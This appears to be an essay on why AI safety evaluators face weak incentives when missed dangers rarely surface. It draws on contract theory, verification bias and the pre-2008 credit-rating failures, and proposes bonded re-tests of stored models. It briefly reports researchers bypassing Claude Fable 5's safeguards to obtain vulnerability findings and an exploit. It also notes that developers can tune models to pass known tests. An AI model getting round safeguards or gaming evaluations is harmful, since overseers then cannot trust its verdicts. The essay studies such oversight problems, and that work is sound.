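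A second objection is that users test a popular model far more than any evaluator could. If one attempt in 100,000 brings out a hidden capability, a million independent attempts will almost certainly find it. For abilities that people enjoy showing off, *r* may well be higher than in finance. But someone who gets real help with a weapon has good reason to keep quiet. Safeguards also stop most users before they learn what the model can do, so a dangerous capability may become apparent only when someone bypasses the safeguards or steals the model. As Brundage and colleagues point out, a model can also cause harm even if its developer never releases it, in which case the public cannot test it.

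Developers can also store each model so later evaluators can test it with stronger methods. This could raise *r* considerably for capability verdicts if someone pays for the re-test and publishes the result. It would help less with a propensity that appears only in circumstances no tester has thought of, and it would not show directly whether a probability estimate was right.

Many evaluators are non-profit groups or government bodies, which are not motivated by fees alone. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing arrangements in nine industries and describes what motivates each type of auditor. Public bodies face public scrutiny. Auditors appointed by a public body have to do good work to be appointed again, while auditors chosen by the company they audit have reason to be lenient. These are idealised types, and the study did not measure which arrangements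 work best. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of advanced models. Apollo Research wants regulators to choose the auditors, because an auditor with only a few large customers may fear losing one.

Removing the fee removes a reason to be lenient, but it does not by itself give evaluators a reason to be thorough. Public scrutiny works only if the public hears about mistakes. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, notes that many governments are immune from liability and that officials respond more to political than to economic incentives. Political pressure, however, also tends to follow visible failures. Conscience does not depend on *r*, and it may explain much of the careful work that evaluators do now. But conscientious evaluators can learn from their mistakes only if they find out about them, so a low *r* makes it harder for them to improve,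 even if it never makes them less careful.

Even a disaster may not show who was wrong. Attackers might use several models, one of them with its safeguards removed, and combine what they learn with advice from elsewhere. The evaluator could then reply that its verdict covered only the original model and a week of expert effort. Weil also describes causes too remote for liability, such as a developer whose published research helps rivals catch up and so pushes the leading companies to take less care. However, Apollo Research warns that developers may use their auditors as a legal shield after an accident, which would draw attention to the auditor's report.

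### Holmstrom's informativeness principle

Contract theory gives a reason to look for substitutes even when the truth rarely comes to light. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied a principal who pays an agent but cannot see how hard the agent works. The outcome, *x*, depends partly on effort, *a*, and partly on luck. If pay depends on *x* alone, the agent bears some of the bad luck and still works less than the principal would like.

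Holmstrom asked when both sides could gain by making pay depend on a further signal, *y*. His answer, the informativeness principle, is that *y* has value if and only if it carries information about effort that *x* does not already contain. Formally, *y* is worthless when the joint probability density of *x* and *y* factors as

*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*x*, *a*)

because someone who knows *x* then learns nothing more about *a* from *y*. Otherwise even a very noisy signal has some value, as long as it costs nothing to obtain and use. One of Holmstrom's examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before breaking down. Some breakdowns come from a part outside the repairman's control. If the employer can find out which part failed, a contract that pays more when the repairman was not responsible makes both of them better off.

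For an AI evaluator, *x* is whether a missed danger comes to light. Usually none does, whether the work was careful or careless, so *x* contains little information about effort, and almost any other evidence adds some. Direct evidence of effort can also make a small penalty effective. Holmstrom notes that random checks work well when they are precise, and that even a tiny chance of a check is enough if penalties can be high enough. For the evaluator with $5m, the extra checking was not worthwhile however likely exposure was. But if an inspector could tell for certain whether the evaluator had done the work, and being caught skipping it cost the full $5m, inspecting slightly more than one job in five would make the work worthwhile.

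*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) describes the principle as what economists believe to be the most robust result in the theory of hidden effort, and extends it to cases where one of Holmstrom's technical assumptions fails. But the principle does not say how much a signal is worth, and a signal can be informative and still cost more than it saves. Whether a substitute for the truth is worth having depends on four questions:

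1. Does it track the truth? Holmstrom's principle requires only information about effort, and an evaluator can work hard on tests that would never reveal the danger. The signal has to go with a lower chance of missing something. Bova similarly warns that methods for catching small failures must overlap enough with those needed for the risks that regulators want to prevent.
2. How soon does it arrive? In Holmstrom's model the signal is there when the principal settles the agent's pay. A signal that comes years later has less effect on the evaluator, and by then the developer may have released the model.
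3. Can it be gamed? Holmstrom's agent chooses only how hard to work, but an evaluator can also work on whatever improves the signal. Secrecy does not always prevent this kind of distortion. When Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six AI companies and thirteen benchmarks, making benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most of them but widened it on a few.
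4. Can a penalty rest on it? Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2017) show that an informative signal can be worthless when limits on pay prevent the principal from acting on it. An evaluator that has already lost everything it owns cannot lose more when further evidence arrives. Heavy penalties can also drive good evaluators away, and Bova expects that nobody would audit at all if even careful auditors risked large fines. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice, in which case a penalty would need evidence that the auditor had departed from it.

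## False alarms and missed dangers: which errors come to light

An evaluator that flagged every model as dangerous would never miss a danger, so false alarms matter as well. They can be as hard to expose as missed dangers. Developers and governments usually respond to an alarm by withholding the model or restricting its use, and then nobody finds out what it would have done otherwise.

### What outsiders see after each verdict

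Suppose an evaluator tests 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. The evaluator flags 8 of the dangerous models and 9 of the 90 harmless ones. Developers restrict the 17 flagged models and release the other 83.

| | Dangerous model | Harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | Correct alarm (8 models). The restriction costs money, and usually no harm follows. | False alarm (9 models). The restriction costs money, and no harm follows. |
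| **Cleared** | Missed danger (2 models). Usually no visible harm follows, but an incident or a re-test occasionally exposes the mistake. | Correct clearance (81 models). No harm follows. |

Two of the 83 cleared models are dangerous, an error rate of 2.4%. If one miss in ten comes to light, the public will learn of 0.2 misses on average, and the apparent error rate will be 0.24%. There is an 81% chance that neither miss comes to light, in which case the evaluator will appear to have missed nothing.

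More than half of the alarms are false, but outsiders cannot tell which. They can see what the restrictions cost, since customers complain and sales fall immediately. However, justified restrictions cost money too, so outsiders cannot use the cost to tell whether an alarm was false.

### Selective labels and verification bias

Courts have a similar problem with bail. A court can learn whether a defendant would return for trial or commit another crime only if the judge releases them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) called this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases receive a "label", or known outcome. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes the general difficulty that the data for judging a decision system come from that same system.

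Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial way round this problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. To test an algorithm, they started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, because the outcomes of those cases were known. They counted the defendants the algorithm rated riskiest as jailed until the release rate matched that of a stricter judge, then compared the two failure rates. This works if there are many cases and strict and lenient judges receive similar ones. It is hard to apply to frontier models, because there are few of them and each usually gets a single release decision.

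In medicine, researchers more often lack outcomes for the patients whom a test clears. Doctors recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only if a blood test reads above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that unless researchers correct for this verification bias, they overestimate the test's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it catches) and underestimate its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Begg and Greenes (1983) worked out a correction. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them.

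Suppose researchers in the example could establish the truth about all 17 flagged models but only a random tenth of the cleared ones. On average they would find 8 correct alarms, 9 false alarms, 0.2 missed dangers and 8.1 correct clearances. The evaluator's sensitivity would then seem to be 8/8.2, or 98%, instead of the true 80%, and its specificity would seem to be 8.1/17.1, or 47%, instead of the true 90%.

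Begg and Greenes's correction assumes that the unchecked cases resemble the checked cases with the same test result. Here, it counts each checked clearance ten times, which gives the right answer on average. But *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* used simulations to show that such corrections fail when there are few false negatives. If the researchers check 8 of the 83 cleared models, they have an 82% chance of finding neither missed danger and putting the sensitivity at 100%. If they find one, the correction counts it as about ten and the estimate drops to 44%, so no sample of 8 can give an estimate near the true 80%.

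In AI evaluation, both missed dangers and false alarms are hard to detect. A court soon knows when a released defendant fails to appear, but a missed danger in a released model may never surface. Doctors can use a biopsy to settle whether an alarming blood test was right, but evaluators have no equivalent test for a model they have flagged.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on a given subject. OpenAI withheld the largest version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two Brown University graduates had published a replica in August.

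The alarm about GPT-2 was probably false, at least about large-scale harm. The feared abuses would have been frequent if they had happened at all, and OpenAI eventually let anyone download the full model, so people could see what happened without the restriction. Some doubt remains because machine-written text carries no label, so a modest amount of GPT-2 spam could have gone unnoticed. OpenAI had said at the outset that it was unsure whether withholding the model was right, and a temporary precaution can be reasonable even if the danger turns out not to exist.

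### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with tighter security against theft of the model and with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block answers useful for making biological weapons. Its policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule it out. Anthropic might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that they were unnecessary.

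The verdict "We cannot rule it out" is hard to prove wrong. Even if someone later showed that Opus 4 was harmless, Anthropic may still have been unable to rule out the danger in May 2025.

In one of Anthropic's trials, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%. The second score was 2.53 times the first, close to the threshold of 2.8, and every plan contained critical failures. In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk the model posed. By then it was giving the same safeguards to every model of similar or greater general ability, and reserving the expensive trials for weaker models that might not need the safeguards. This saves money, but newer models get the 2025 precaution without a new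 trial of whether they need it.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) came closer to observing what happens without the safeguards. They gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with the safety classifiers off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

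This is only weak evidence that the precaution was unnecessary for novices. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few participants succeeded, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Among participants with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case.

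By contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without it. The models alone often did even better, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an accidental experiment. Anthropic's classifiers failed to cover about 50,000 contractors who rated and tested models between May 2025 and April 2026. After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a model search the conversations for harmful biology. Almost all of the 1,197 transcripts flagged as high risk came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

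This is reassuring about those contractors but is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is. If one person in a million would try to build a biological weapon, there is only about a 5% chance that a group of 50,000 includes such a person. The gap did expose a different mistake, which was that Anthropic had called the risk from its models "very low" in February without considering these contractors. It revised that to "low" in August. The error could come to light without anyone being harmed, but Anthropic had to look for it and publish what it found.

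Some people try to misuse the models. WDBO, an American broadcaster, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had found users attempting research that could have led to biological weapons. So the safeguards may be part of the reason no attack has followed.

### Claude Fable 5

Goldman (2026) reported that Anthropic at first considered its Mythos-class models too dangerous to release because they were so good at finding software vulnerabilities. On 9 June 2026, it released one to the public as Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and gave selected partners a less restricted version called Mythos 5. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

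According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not specify the government's concern. The company later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it responded by giving the same work to less capable models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

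Such a comparison can discredit an alarm within days, without anyone waiting to see whether harm occurs. If an attacker could already get the same help elsewhere, restricting one model achieves little. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, while it was losing business and preparing to sell shares to the public. The tests also covered only what the Amazon researchers had elicited, and another bypass might have elicited more. And if weaker models could do the same work, the evaluators of those models may have missed a danger.

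The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, after what Fortune (2026) described as two weeks of joint work with the company. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The public therefore never saw how the original version would have fared. In September, Anthropic (2026) published selected cases of misuse it had disrupted since December. Only one involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was a case of illicit distillation (training one model on another's outputs). This could mean that the alarm was false, that the safeguards worked, or that the company did not detect some misuse.

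Users could see some of the drawbacks of caution from the beginning. The launch safeguards interrupted less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, and users were notified when this happened. But users cannot complain about a restriction they do not know about, and Goldman also reports that Anthropic had covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, a policy it reversed a day after launch.

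It can be hard to tell whether even a single blocked request was a false alarm. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request for help with such work could come from a pharmacologist or from a poisoner posing as one.

### Open-weight models as a natural experiment

Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. If such a model becomes as capable as a restricted one some months later, its use may show what would have happened without the restriction, much as the lenient judge's decisions do in the bail study. The Brown graduates' copy of GPT-2 was an early case. Kimi K2.7 may be another, since its developer published the weights of earlier Kimi K2 models.

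The comparison is most useful when the feared harm is common and easy to recognise. If an evaluator warns that a model will let amateurs break into poorly defended websites, and an open-weight equivalent produces no rise in break-ins over the next year, the warning was probably exaggerated. If break-ins rise and investigators trace them to the open-weight model, the warning looks justified.

If the alarm was about a rare catastrophe, a few years without one after the open-weight release provide little evidence about whether the alarm was right, as with any other estimate of a small risk.

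Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to partners for defensive work while keeping it from the general public. If defenders use the months before an open-weight equivalent arrives to repair the flaws such a model can find, the equivalent will do less damage. Critics might then call the restriction a false alarm, even though it gave defenders time to prevent the harm.

The two models may not be equally dangerous either. Models with similar scores on general tests can differ greatly in one skill, particularly if a developer has removed hazardous biology from one model's training data. Developers also choose which models to release with open weights. If they hold back the ones that worry them most, the open-weight models will be comparatively harmless, and the selective labels problem returns.

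Misuse of open-weight models is also hard to detect. A company that runs its own model can search its records for misuse, as Anthropic did with the contractors' conversations. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer leaves the company no such record, so investigators may never connect the model to a crime. Much of what happens once the restriction is lifted is therefore hard to observe, which limits what the experiment can show.

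### The evaluator's public record

A more lenient evaluator than the one in the example might flag only 4 of the 10 dangerous models and 1 harmless one. It would miss six dangers, while the stricter evaluator misses two. If each miss has a one-in-ten chance of coming to light, the lenient evaluator has a 53% chance of having no known misses and about a 60% chance of having no more known misses than the stricter one.

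Developers, however, will notice straight away that the strict evaluator restricted 17 models and the lenient one only 5. The strict evaluator gets little credit for its 8 correct alarms because a good alarm can prevent the event that would have proved it right, just as a going-concern warning can keep a company from failing by prompting its owners to put in more money. If developers choose their own evaluators, they have an obvious reason to prefer the lenient one.

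A government body may instead err toward false alarms. The public would blame it if a disaster followed a clearance, while a false alarm mainly harms the developer and its customers. It can also defend almost any alarm by saying that the danger was real and the restriction worked. An evaluator that cares only about its record and does not need to please developers is safest reporting, for every model, that it "cannot rule out" a danger.

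## Credit ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The borrower usually chooses and pays the agency, and investors rely on the grade it gives, from AAA down. Before 2008 the three large agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, used the same grades for a fairly new product, securities made from pools of home loans. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of these securities from 2000 to 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody’s Faulted for Chasing Market Share* (2010) reports that Moody's rated 9,029 of them AAA in 2006. The commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA that year.

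The rating of mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis is probably the closest historical parallel to AI evaluation. The rating agencies were paid by the firms whose securities they rated, they had little history to base their ratings on, and the accuracy of those ratings became clear only years later, all at once.

### Pooling and tranching

Suppose a bank owns two bonds. Each should repay $1 but has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The bank puts both into a pool and sells two $1 claims on it, called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first dollar of any loss, so it fails if either bond defaults, while the senior tranche fails only if both default.

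If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and the junior one 19% of the time. The bank has made one fairly safe security out of two risky ones. But if the bonds always default together, the senior tranche fails 10% of the time, so it is no safer than either bond.

Between these extremes, the chance that both bonds default is

*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

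where *p* is each bond's chance of default and *ρ* is the correlation between the defaults. With *p* at 10% and a correlation of only 0.2, the senior tranche fails 2.8% of the time. An agency that assumed independence would therefore understate the risk almost threefold, even if it had judged each bond perfectly.

The bank can repeat the process with two junior tranches from separate pairs of bonds. If all the defaults are independent, the new senior tranche fails 19% × 19%, or 3.6%, of the time. Securities built by pooling and tranching other debts are called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Mortgage securities rated below AAA could be hard to sell, as the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission explains, and CDOs became their main new buyers. The agencies then rated most of the resulting CDO tranches AAA.

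### Small errors in the assumptions

In *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009), Coval, Jurek and Stafford simulated this process on a larger scale. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and was rated just below investment grade, the level that many investors require. Defaults had a correlation of 0.2 within each pool and zero between pools. The middle tranche of each pool absorbed losses between 6% and 12% and earned the lowest investment-grade rating. They then combined the 40 middle tranches into a second-round CDO and divided it in the same proportions. Its middle tranche qualified for AAA.

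They then changed the assumptions. When the bonds' chance of default was 7.5% instead of 5%, the AAA tranche deserved only the lowest investment-grade rating. At 10%, it lost half its expected value and fell off the rating scale. Raising the correlation within pools from 0.2 to 0.6, with the chance of default unchanged, reduced the tranche's value by a quarter. The senior tranches of the original pools held up much better. Doubling the chance of default lowered their rating but reduced their expected value by only 0.01%.

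Real mortgage CDOs were less diversified than these simulated ones. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) examined 534 CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007. Each held about 150 securities on average, but about 70% of the holdings were mortgage and home-equity securities, and another 19% were tranches of other CDOs, mostly also tied to housing. About three quarters of the assets dated from 2005 and 2006. A national fall in house prices could therefore hurt nearly all of these assets.

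Benmelech and Dlugosz also compared Moody's ratings of structured securities, which pool other debts, with its ratings of corporate bonds. They measured downgrades in notches, the single steps of the rating scale.

| Securities and period | Share downgraded | Average downgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds, 2002 | 30.2% | 1.8 notches |
| Structured securities, 2002 | 4.1% | 2.9 notches |
| Structured securities, 2007 | 7.2% | 4.7 notches |
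| Structured securities, January to September 2008 | 6.7% | 5.6 notches |

Corporate credit ratings changed often but only slightly, even in a bad year. Ratings of structured securities, such as those backed by mortgages, changed less often, but the later changes were drastic. In the first nine months of 2008, AAA securities accounted for 31% of downgrades of structured securities, while Moody's had hardly ever downgraded AAA corporate bonds. By February 2009, financial institutions worldwide had written down $520bn, 42% of it on collateralized debt obligations made from other structured securities.

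A downgrade is a change in the agency's opinion and does not prove that investors lost money. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Ospina and Uhlig followed payments on private mortgage securities and found that those rated AAA had lost only 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. This fits the simulation, in which the senior first-round tranches withstood fairly large errors but the second-round CDOs did not. The CDO ratings were the worst mistake, and the 83% figure makes the ratings of ordinary mortgage securities look worse than they turned out to be.

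### Why the agencies' record gave no warning

The agencies had rated corporate bonds for about a century, and investors assumed that AAA meant the same thing on a CDO as on a corporate bond. But an analyst who rates a single company does not need to know whether it will default at the same time as others. Coval and colleagues point out that the agencies therefore did not have to take a view on correlation until they began rating pools. Their good record on corporate bonds was evidence of skill at rating companies one at a time, which is different from estimating correlation.

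The rating agencies also had little relevant data. Lending to borrowers with weak credit grew from $97bn in 1996 to about $600bn in 2006, so most of these loans had never been through a housing slump. Thousands of mortgage securities had performed well before the crisis, but all of them had benefited from the same rise in house prices, so they were not thousands of separate tests.

An outsider could still find the weakness by asking. On a conference call in March 2007, an analyst at the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch what its model assumed about house prices. Fitch said the model assumed steady growth, as in the previous fifty years, and would break down completely if prices fell by 1% or 2% a year for an extended period. It added that the damage might reach AAA securities. First Pacific's chief executive described the call in a speech that June, and Coval and colleagues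 reproduce his account.

A smaller failure had also occurred in 2002 and 2003, when Moody's downgraded 4% to 5% of structured securities a year, by about three notches on average. CDOs made from risky corporate bonds did especially badly. Investors abandoned that product, and by 2003 new issues had fallen to 2.4% of their 2000 peak. The agencies lost that line of business, but investors still trusted their ratings of other CDOs, a much larger market in which new issues grew from $157bn in 2004 to $552bn in 2006.

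### Fees now, errors later

A rating agency earned most of its fee when a security went on sale, but learned whether its rating was right only over the next several years, as borrowers repaid or defaulted. According to a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the three agencies' yearly revenue rose from under $3bn in 2002 to over $6bn in 2007, and most of the increase came from complex securities. In 2006, Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured products and 32% from corporate bonds.

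Many people expected concern for reputation to keep the agencies careful anyway. A committee at the Bank for International Settlements concluded in 2005 that the conflict of interest was unlikely to be much worse for structured products than for ordinary bonds. But an employee may leave before the firm's reputation suffers. In December 2006 a manager at one agency wrote to a colleague hoping they would all be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters".

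The agencies also had some control over when problems became public, because investors treated a downgrade as the official sign of trouble. According to Insurance Journal (2011), a Senate panel concluded that Moody's and S&P kept giving top ratings for months after the housing market had begun to collapse. The panel called their mass downgrades in July 2007 the immediate trigger of the financial crisis. A certifier has a strong reason to delay admitting an error if the admission could cause a panic.

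### Conflict of interest, model error and shopping for ratings

The Commission blamed the ratings on pressure from the firms that paid for them, flawed computer models and the pursuit of market share, among other causes. These causes are hard to separate, since a rating agency can profit from a flawed model. Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report* notes that four of the Commission's members dissented from the report.

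Some of the errors were certainly honest. In May 2008 Moody's admitted that a programming mistake had led it to give AAA ratings to billions of dollars of securities. Luo and Tang tested a model in which a hidden common factor can raise many borrowers' risk at once. If estimated on enough historical data, the model would have reduced the volume of AAA-rated CDO securities by 12% on average. Investors and bank regulators also relied on the ratings, and they had less reason than the agencies to want them inflated.

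A comparison with CDOs made from corporate loans also suggests that payment by the client cannot be the whole explanation. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings*, studied 3,912 tranches of these CDOs. AAA tranches made up 70.7% of their value, although in 85% of the deals the underlying loans had an average rating of only B, well below investment grade. The agencies had the same conflict of interest and used similar methods, yet by 2009 these CDOs had not been downgraded as dramatically as mortgage CDOs. The assumptions about housing must account for much of the difference.

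Model error does not explain the adjustments one agency made after running its model. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs and compared the share of each that would have been rated AAA under the agency's main model with the share that received the rating. In a 2009 draft, they found that 84% of the adjustments enlarged the AAA share and that the average adjustment added 12.1% of the CDO's value to it. For the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA shares under the model, the agency raised the share from 42.6% to 69.4%. For the fifth with the largest shares, it added essentially nothing.

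Analysts may have had good reasons to depart from a model, such as an experienced manager or insurance on the securities, but none of the several reasons Griffin and Tang tested explained the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely, so the agency's judgment apparently made the ratings less accurate. Before April 2007, more than nine in ten of the AAA tranches met only the agency's own default standard for AA. In their draft, Griffin and Tang estimate that the AAA tranches would have earned BBB on average without the adjustments and the looser default standard. The data come from a single agency, but the adjustments are hard to attribute to a short history of house prices, because they came on top of any errors in the model.

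A narrower explanation is that issuers shopped for ratings, approaching several agencies and hiring the most lenient. Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for evidence of this in some 28,000 securities held by the 534 CDOs. After allowing for the type of security and its date, they found that securities with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with three, which is consistent with shopping. The unadjusted figures show the opposite pattern, as Moody's, S&P or Fitch had downgraded 12.8% of securities with one rating by January 2008 and 21.8% of those with three. Shopping also fits an episode from December 2005, when S&P updated its criteria and put 18 deals under review, 14 of which had a rating from S&P alone.

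Shopping cannot explain most of the failure, because more than 80% of the securities had two or three ratings. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with only one rating. They attribute this to catering, in which an agency raises its rating to match a more lenient rival. The threat of losing an issuer's business is enough to cause this, even if the issuer never goes elsewhere. A second rating may therefore only repeat the first one's mistake. S&P and Moody's gave the same grade to about 70% of the securities that both rated.

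The rating process made it easy for banks to exploit leniency. They had free access to the agencies' rating software and could redesign a CDO until it got the ratings they wanted. If an agency refused, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another. Even an unbiased model would produce inflated ratings under these conditions, because banks would tend to choose the assets whose risks it underestimated.

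Shared errors about housing probably explain why the failure was so large. The conflict of interest better explains why the agencies' discretionary changes nearly always favoured the client, and why the agencies had so little desire to look for those errors.

### Settlements, disclosure and market share

The US Justice Department sued S&P in 2013. S&P settled in February 2015, paying $1.375bn to the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia. Moody's settled similar claims in January 2017 for about $864m. Both signed statements of facts about their conduct without admitting that they had broken the law.

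The two settlements come to about $2.2bn, or 0.4% of the write-downs that financial institutions had reported by early 2009. They also came late. At the 8% discount rate used earlier for auditors, the $1.375bn that S&P paid in 2015 was worth about $0.69bn in 2006, when it was still rating these securities. Losing business hurt the agencies sooner. Their revenue from structured products almost disappeared, and by 2008 their share prices had halved.

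*Economic Considerations in Litigation Against Credit Rating Agencies* (Zhou and Kumar, 2012) describes how the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tightened regulation of the agencies, increased disclosure, and sought to make the agencies liable for erroneous ratings. One provision exposed an agency to liability as an expert if a prospectus quoted its rating with its consent. The agencies refused to consent, and new public issues of asset-backed securities stopped because rules at the time required issuers to disclose ratings in the prospectus. The threat of liability failed because the market could not do without the agencies. Within days, the SEC told issuers that it would not enforce the disclosure requirement, and it later extended this relief indefinitely.

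Rating agencies must still publish their performance. SEC rules adopted in 2014 require them to report in a standard format how many securities of each grade they upgraded or downgraded and how many defaulted, over one, three and ten years, so investors can compare agencies. But a new product takes years to build up a record, and even a good ten-year record may again reflect only favorable conditions.

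Moody's, S&P and Fitch still account for more than 90% of the ratings outstanding in the United States, though smaller rivals have gained market share in structured products. An auditor's clients can move to a firm with a better reputation, as many of Andersen's did. When all the leading rating agencies have made the same mistake, clients have no obviously better one to move to, so each agency loses less business than it would have if it had failed alone.

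### Rating agencies and AI evaluators

Developers that choose and pay their own evaluators can pressure them as banks pressured the rating agencies. A developer that knows the tests in advance can also adjust a model until it passes. AI evaluators have little history to work from, and safe use of today's models may be as poor a guide to a new kind of model as the record of corporate bonds was to CDOs.

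The analogy is limited because errors in credit ratings are easier to discover than errors in AI audits. A bond has a schedule of payments, so the lender knows when a borrower misses one. Someone eventually counts the defaults, whether or not the rating agency wants to know. There are also enough securities to test the ratings statistically. Fitch estimates that 0.19% of AAA corporate bonds default within ten years. At that rate, about 17 of the 9,029 mortgage securities from 2006 would have defaulted, so several hundred defaults would clearly have discredited the ratings. A dangerous capability in an AI model need not become apparent by any particular date, and each developer releases only a few frontier models a year.

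From January 2006, investors could also follow a set of market indices that tracked the cost of insuring mortgage securities against default. One index, for BBB-rated securities issued in early 2007, fell from 98.35 to about 5 by August 2008. Traders who doubted the ratings could profit by betting against the securities. An outsider who doubts an evaluator's verdict on an AI model has no comparable market to bet in, and often no access to the model.

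The agencies' failure therefore counts against the idea that later discovery is enough to keep certifiers careful. For mortgage ratings, the chance of discovery, one of the two parts of *r*, was close to 1, far above the roughly one third estimated for corporate fraud, and the agencies were still careless. They could expect to be found out only after several profitable years, and along with all their main competitors. An AI evaluator may face the same delay, with no certainty that anyone will ever count the dangers it missed.

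## Re-testing stored models with stronger methods

The rating agencies' mistakes came to light when borrowers missed mortgage payments, but a danger that an AI evaluator overlooked usually stays hidden unless someone looks for it. A stored model does not change, so another evaluator can give it a harder test years later and may show that the original verdict was wrong without anyone being harmed.

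### How a re-test scheme would work

A regulator or an industry body could run such a scheme in six steps:

1. On the day of the verdict, the developer stores the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The evaluator stores its prompts, tools, settings and logs, with a written verdict that names the danger, the score that would count as dangerous and the limit on effort.
2. The evaluator pays a bond into an account that it does not control.
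3. After a year, say, the body draws some of the verdicts at random. Nobody knows in advance which ones it will draw.
4. A new team repeats the original test to make sure that it gets the original result, then tests the model again with the best methods now available.
5. The team compares the new result with the written verdict. If the model has crossed the line, a second team checks that the success is genuine.
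6. An evaluator that missed a danger forfeits its bond. The others get theirs back with interest.

METR proposed something similar in its guidelines for elicitation. Evaluators would declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team would later try to improve it that much. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way when it wrote the guidelines. The guidelines set no penalty for a wrong declaration.

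In the audit example, $1m of extra checking cut the chance of a miss by eight percentage points, and broke even at a penalty of $625m when only 2% of misses came to light. If the body re-tests 30% of verdicts and a re-test finds half of the real misses, *r* rises to 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. The break-even penalty falls to $1m ÷ (0.08 × 0.15), or about $83m. It varies widely with both assumptions:

| Share of verdicts re-tested | Re-test finds 25% of misses | Re-test finds 50% | Re-test finds 90% |
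|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500m | $250m | $139m |
| 30% | $167m | $83m | $46m |
| 100% | $50m | $25m | $14m |

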